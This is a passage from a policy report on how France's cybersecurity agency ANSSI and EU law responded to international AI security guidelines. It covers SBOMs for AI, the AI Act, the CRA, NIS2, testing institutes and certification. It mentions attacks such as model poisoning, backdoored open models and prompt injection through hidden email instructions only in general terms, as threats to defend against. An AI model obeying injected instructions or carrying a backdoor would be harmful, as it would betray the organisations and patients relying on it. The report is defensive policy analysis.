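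The 2025 joint analysis advised disconnecting an affected machine from the internet in the first hours of an attack but leaving it powered on, so that investigators don't lose evidence. It also called for vulnerability alerts that data scientists could understand, since the people who maintain models often don't have a cybersecurity background. It criticized the lack of standard security criteria for comparing models when choosing one.

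Participants also returned to the question of responsibility, holding that AI suppliers must protect their customers and that customers must take reasonable care over what they buy and how they use it. This position is closer to the Guidelines than the joint analysis is. However, ANSSI notes that the recommendations do not commit the participants or the organisers.

The exercise is better evidence of what worried specialists than of how well they would cope. ANSSI's key figures include 57 press articles but nothing on how the teams performed. ANSSI published the scenario and materials in English so that any organisation could repeat the exercise. ANSSI recommends the joint analysis, the 2024 guide, the coding paper with Germany's BSI and the exercise kit for further reading, but not the Guidelines.

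### The G7's list of ingredients

ANSSI took over the presidency of the G7's cybersecurity working group on 1 January 2026, according to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*. The group brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity authorities, so ANSSI was again working with the Americans.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's main work on AI security was a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. An ordinary SBOM lists the components in a piece of software. The group set out the idea in June 2025 in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), then spent August 2025 to February 2026 deciding what an AI inventory should contain. It published the resulting minimum elements with the European Commission in May 2026 (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

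The elements fall into seven clusters: the inventory itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance indicators. The entry for a model includes its producer, its version, the earlier model it came from, and a hash for detecting alterations. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular open model, the firm behind the hospital's assistant could use these details to check within minutes whether it had used that model or one derived from it. Without them, it might have to ask every supplier.

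NCSC and CISA had already asked providers to document their models and training data, and the 2025 analysis recommended that organisations map their supply chains. The G7 agencies turned these general requests into named fields that software can read. They state that the fields are not mandatory and create no standards or legislation, so a supplier can still refuse to provide the inventory.

ANSSI was one of the seven national agencies that published the elements, but Italy's ACN and Germany's BSI led the work. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI congratulates them on negotiating the text.

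ANSSI had a larger part in the declaration that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) adopted in Paris on 27 May, since it hosted and led the meeting. AI was one of the French presidency's four priorities, alongside post-quantum cryptography, telecommunications and the security of small businesses. The agencies named model poisoning, compromised supply chains and leaks of sensitive data as risks to AI systems, and suggested that international standards could help countries take the same approach to securing models. On small businesses, they wrote that the parties best able to address a risk, particularly technology vendors, should be expected to do so. The Guidelines follow the same principle, but the agencies don't mention them.

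The group planned a second meeting for autumn 2026, before the United States takes over the presidency for 2027.

### Papers with and without ANSSI's name

ANSSI has not joined every international paper on AI security since the Guidelines. On 30 April 2026, Australia's cybersecurity centre and its partners released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on the risks of AI agents. The NSA (2026) names co-sealing agencies from Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, which with Australia form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. No agency from continental Europe took part, so ANSSI's absence is little evidence of what it thinks of the advice.

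| Date | Paper | ANSSI's part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI coding assistants | Wrote it with BSI |
| February 2025 | Joint risk analysis | Led it |
| June 2025 | G7 vision of an SBOM for AI | Published it with the other G7 partners |
| August 2025 | Zero trust for LLM-based systems | Wrote it with BSI |
| April 2026 | Careful adoption of AI agents | None |
| May 2026 | G7 minimum elements of an SBOM for AI | Co-published it; ACN and BSI led |

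American agencies and ANSSI continued to work together after February 2025. CISA co-published the G7 elements, and in July 2026 ANSSI was listed alongside CISA, the NSA and the FBI on CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers software in general.

The Guidelines were still missing from ANSSI's AI web page in June 2026. The page lists the G7 elements under *Jointly led international publications* even though ACN and BSI led them, so ANSSI does not apply that label strictly. But the oldest entry under that heading dates from November 2024, a year after the Guidelines. Readers of the page can still find the Guidelines through the bibliography of the 2024 guide or a footnote in the joint analysis.

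## Whether France acted on the Guidelines

The Guidelines contain no instructions for governments, so France could neither comply with them nor breach them. It could still have acted on them by requiring ministries or companies to follow the advice, building the means to test AI systems, or finding out whether anyone in France was following the advice.

The French state has a direct reason to follow the advice because it also provides AI systems. Its digital directorate, DINUM, developed a generative AI tool called Albert.

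The Guidelines were published in November 2023, so they cannot have caused anything that France or the EU had already begun by then. According to ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, the agency has worked on AI since 2017, at first mainly on using it to detect attacks, and extended that work to securing AI systems in 2022. ANSSI would probably have written a guide even if NCSC and CISA had never written theirs.

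### What binds the ministries

An AI assistant installed by a ministry is subject to the same rules as the ministry's other information systems. Under a decree of April 2022, an official must formally accept a system's remaining security risks before the ministry puts it into service. The official can use ANSSI's 2024 guide to decide what to check, but the decree doesn't require it.

The *Cloud au centre* circular, which ANSSI cites in the 2024 guide, is stricter about hosting. In the May 2023 version, the Prime Minister told ministries they could put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud only if the provider had SecNumCloud or an equivalent European qualification and was immune from access by non-European authorities. Parliament wrote a similar requirement into law in May 2024. For ministries, ANSSI's advice to prefer SecNumCloud for sensitive AI systems (R14) largely repeats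 a rule six months older than the Guidelines.

Neither the decree nor the circular makes the rest of the advice mandatory. For example, a ministry could let an assistant read outside email and send replies by itself, which R27 warns against, without breaking either text, as long as it hosts the data properly and the responsible official accepts the risk. A minister could choose to impose the 2024 guide internally, and some may have done so.

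ANSSI also influences ministries by helping them with AI. It made AI in public administration one of its priorities for 2025 and supported the deployment of Albert, the state's own AI system. This is the best evidence that the state applied ANSSI's expertise to its own AI, although ANSSI doesn't report which recommendations Albert follows.

At a press conference on 19 November 2026, transcribed in info.gouv.fr's *Cybersécurité* (2026), Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu admitted that ministries had for years been tempted to spend money on new applications rather than on protecting existing ones. He announced much tighter discipline for ministries and budgets reserved for cybersecurity. He said some ministries were behind but refused to name them.

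Lecornu was responding to attacks, including a large theft of data from the tax administration that summer. He had announced earlier measures on 30 April, including a national authority for digital affairs and AI, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Nothing in either announcement indicates that the Guidelines prompted the measures.

### What the law requires of companies

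Three pieces of EU legislation cover much of the same ground as the Guidelines, and unlike the Guidelines they carry penalties.

| Law | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 | ANSSI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties for models apply; those for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Gives expert support to other authorities |
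| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | Secure design, updates and repair of vulnerabilities in digital products | Reporting duties apply; the rest follow by 11 December 2027 | Oversees the bodies that assess products, receives vulnerability reports, supports the market regulator |
| NIS2 directive | Risk management and incident reporting by organisations in 18 sectors | French bill still awaiting final adoption | Would inspect organisations and order corrections |

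Article 15 of the AI Act covers the attacks that the Guidelines describe. It requires providers of high-risk systems to protect those systems against outsiders who try to change how they behave, including, where appropriate, through data poisoning and malicious inputs. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit checks and policing. The hospital's appointment assistant is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

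Providers of high-risk systems were to comply from 2 August 2026. A new regulation that came into force six days before that date postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. Providers of AI embedded in products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to the industry federation Leaseurope. Article 15 therefore does not bind a French company that sells recruitment software until December 2027. Until then, the company has the Guidelines and ANSSI's guide to go by.

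The AI Act already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the machines they run on. The European Commission supervises those companies, so ANSSI has no enforcement power over them under the Act.

ANSSI has little more power over high-risk systems. In September 2025 the French government chose to rely on regulators that already monitored particular markets, coordinated by the economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the consumer protection authority. ANSSI will advise these regulators on cybersecurity, and PEReN will advise them on performance and robustness. If ANSSI finds a recruitment tool insecure, it will have to persuade another authority to act.

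The CRA comes closer to the Guidelines' firmest principle, that makers should take responsibility for their customers' security. Manufacturers must design products securely, ship them with secure default settings and provide free security updates. They must also keep an inventory of software components, whereas the G7's inventory for AI is optional. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, and the authorities can take a product off the market.

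Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents. ANSSI receives these reports for France. It also assesses and monitors the bodies that will examine the most sensitive products. The radio spectrum agency, ANFR, leads market surveillance with ANSSI's technical support.

The CRA applies to AI software that a company sells as a product, such as an assistant that customers install on their own computers. It mostly doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. The hospital could therefore have stronger legal protection for a program on its own server than for the large model that the program uses over the internet.

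NIS2 concerns the organisations that use technology more than the companies that make it. A hospital under the directive would have to protect the systems it depends on, including any AI assistant it uses, and consider the security of its suppliers. EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law. France missed the deadline, and the Commission has taken France to the EU's Court of Justice.

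The Senate passed the French bill in March 2025, and the Assemblée nationale passed it on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text, according to *Cybersécurité* (2026), from the parliamentary channel LCP. The bill would raise the number of organisations under reinforced obligations from about 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations* (Musset, 2026) reports that these organisations would have time to adapt, with a target of the end of 2028.

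This bill would give ANSSI its most direct powers. ANSSI's inspectors could examine an organisation and impose corrective measures, though a separate commission of judges and experts would decide on penalties. According to *Projet de loi NIS 2* (Loupia, 2026), ANSSI could also make a hospital or telecoms operator tell its customers about an attack, or could itself announce the attack.

An inspector could ask how a hospital controls its AI assistant, but the bill would not automatically make the 2024 guide the standard for judging the answer. ANSSI's draft measures for NIS2 cover what the agency calls the classic areas of cybersecurity. A hospital might satisfy the inspector on passwords, backups and incident reporting while its assistant remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

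ANSSI will also have to cover far more organisations with few extra people. It had 658 staff in 2025, only 24 more than in 2023. Its budget excluding payroll rose to €44.2 million, but €16.3 million of that came from a government amendment to fund the national cybersecurity strategy. Without the amendment, the budget would have been smaller than in 2023.

None of the three laws originated in the Guidelines. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the proposal's cybersecurity article already covered data poisoning. It proposed the CRA in September 2022, and the EU adopted NIS2 that December. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took shape later, but the European Parliament had called for cybersecurity in such models by June 2023. The Guidelines might have influenced a detail of the final texts, but showing this would require evidence from the negotiations. Without it,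 the similarity between the laws and the Guidelines shows only that legislators and security agencies were worried about the same attacks.

### Testing and certification

France's main institution for testing AI is the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), which the government inaugurated on 31 January 2025. It brings together ANSSI, Inria, PEReN and the testing laboratory LNE, according to LNE (2025). ANSSI's parent body, the SGDSN, runs INESIA with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate.

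INESIA's programme has three parts: helping regulators, studying systemic risks, and measuring the performance and reliability of AI systems. Its researchers and engineers come from the four member bodies. One of them, LNE, says it has carried out more than 1,500 AI evaluations. Most of that experience must predate INESIA, since LNE has specialised in the field for over 15 years. In its report on 2025, ANSSI describes the institute's structure and aims but doesn't mention any models the institute had tested or any results.

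INESIA gives France a place to develop tests that companies have no commercial reason to share. But its purpose is wider than that of the Guidelines, and it joined an international network of AI safety institutes that arose from the AI summits. Britain announced the first such institute in the same month the Guidelines came out, so INESIA probably resulted more from the push for these institutes than from the Guidelines ANSSI co-sealed.

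In June 2025, ANSSI launched a more specific testing project called PANAME with the CNIL, PEReN and a national cybersecurity research programme. The partners are writing free software to check whether a model reveals private information from its training data. Before releasing a staff chatbot, a company could use the software to see whether the chatbot might expose salary records it was trained on. The partners spent 2025 specifying the software and planned to release it during 2026.

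Certification is further behind. ANSSI is unusually experienced in certifying ordinary products. Its centre issued 73 of the 313 certificates awarded worldwide under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, more than any other centre. In March 2025 it also issued the first two certificates under the EU's version of the scheme. Its authorisation under the EU scheme covers smart cards, secure hardware, and general software and network products.

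An AI developer could seek a certificate for its product as ordinary software, but the certificate would not necessarily cover how the model handles instructions hidden in an email. The number of possible instructions is practically unlimited, so an evaluator has to decide how many to try and how many failures to accept. In 2025, ANSSI worked with French and foreign partners on methods for evaluating and certifying AI, but it announced no finished scheme in its report.

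This work matches a recommendation to governments in the 2025 joint analysis, so it is linked indirectly to the Guidelines. Until a scheme exists, customers have to rely on the supplier's own tests or pay for an audit.

### Who follows the advice

No one appears to have published a measure of how many French organisations follow the Guidelines or ANSSI's 2024 guide. The available surveys cover only how people use AI.

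A survey of public employees, modernisation.gouv.fr's *Perception des agents publics sur l’arrivée de l’IA au travail* (2026), found that 89% of respondents used AI at work. Some 55% used tools outside the official framework, and only 31% had received training from their employer. People who like AI may have been more willing to answer, so the figures for all public employees could be lower. In a report for three state inspectorates, Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026) estimated that up to 40% of public employees used AI in unregulated ways and warned of major risks to data security.

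These figures don't show how many employees ignored R34, ANSSI's advice never to put sensitive data into public AI tools, because someone can use an unapproved chatbot without revealing anything sensitive, for example to improve a public speech. But a ministry can't check what staff paste into tools it doesn't know they use, and most respondents had no training from their employer to help them judge what was safe to share. ANSSI planned to offer a course on AI and cybersecurity at its training centre from 2026. The centre trained 1,543 people in all subjects in 2025, so the course can reach only a small share of public employees directly.

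The guide that a Campus Cyber working group published in 2026 is better evidence of use. The group went through ANSSI's recommendations one by one and turned them into tasks, such as listing the approved formats for model files and rehearsing a failure of the AI system. Specialists would be unlikely to do this for advice that nobody intended to follow.

The contributors also found some of ANSSI's advice too expensive to follow. ANSSI wants organisations to separate training, deployment and production (R12), but all the contributors had difficulty getting access to graphics processors in their organisations. The guide says the cost makes it impossible to give each environment its own processors within a corporate group. All the contributors also struggled to keep the data on physically separate storage. The guide therefore suggests cheaper substitutes, such as dividing the same storage by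 software or reserving processors virtually rather than physically.

These substitutes are sensible, but an organisation that adopts them gets less protection than ANSSI recommended. R9 says an AI system must not carry out critical actions automatically. The working group advises putting a person in the process or, failing that, getting validation from a senior committee. If the committee approves a type of action once and nobody checks it afterwards, the organisation loses most of the protection R9 was meant to provide.

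The contributors chose to join a working group on AI security, so their organisations are probably more careful than most. If these organisations lack the resources to follow all the advice, a small hospital is unlikely to be able to follow it.

There is even less evidence about developers. Mistral, France's best-known AI company, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code includes measures to stop intruders from stealing the most capable models, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Mistral's signature doesn't show that it used the Guidelines, because a company can follow the code without having read them.

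In a report available from Vie publique, the Court of Auditors found that the state had launched the €1.1 billion second phase of France's national AI strategy without first evaluating it. This criticism concerns how the state planned its spending and provides little evidence about whether the resulting systems are secure.

### Britain's route to a standard

Britain is an example of how a government can act on the Guidelines. In January 2025 its technology ministry published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which explicitly builds on them. The code has 13 principles and assigns tasks to developers, to organisations that operate AI systems and to those that control the data. It marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", so an auditor can tell which measures a company must take if it claims to follow the code.

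The British government then took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation based in the south of France. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers across Europe can now write the standard into a contract, which makes it binding on both companies even though no law requires it. A customer would find it much harder to enforce a promise to follow the Guidelines.

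France's part in this is unclear. National standards bodies, including France's AFNOR, vote on European standards of this kind, but that doesn't show that French experts helped to write the text. ANSSI took part in 43 standards groups in 2025 and lists ETSI among the organisations it deals with. In its chapter on AI, however, it mentions only the work of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, on cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems.

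ANSSI had a good reason to concentrate on the CEN and CENELEC standards. Once the EU has formally recognised them, companies will be able to use them to show that they comply with the AI Act. Britain is outside the EU and had no equivalent law, so a voluntary standard was the most it could get quickly. France could expect binding rules from the EU, so it had less need to turn the Guidelines into rules of its own.

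On this view, France did what one could reasonably expect of a co-sealer. ANSSI wrote more precise advice, helped the state with Albert, led an international analysis and began work on certification. Even Britain, which co-led work on the Guidelines, did not make them compulsory.

In the meantime, companies still decide how much of the advice to follow, and customers bear much of the risk. The delays to NIS2 and to the AI Act's high-risk rules have made this problem more serious. ANSSI isn't to blame for either delay, since it controls neither Parliament nor the EU's timetable. But a hospital that buys an AI assistant in December 2026 still has to negotiate with the supplier for most of its protection. ANSSI could help it now by turning the 2024 guide into model contract clauses, which would need no new law.
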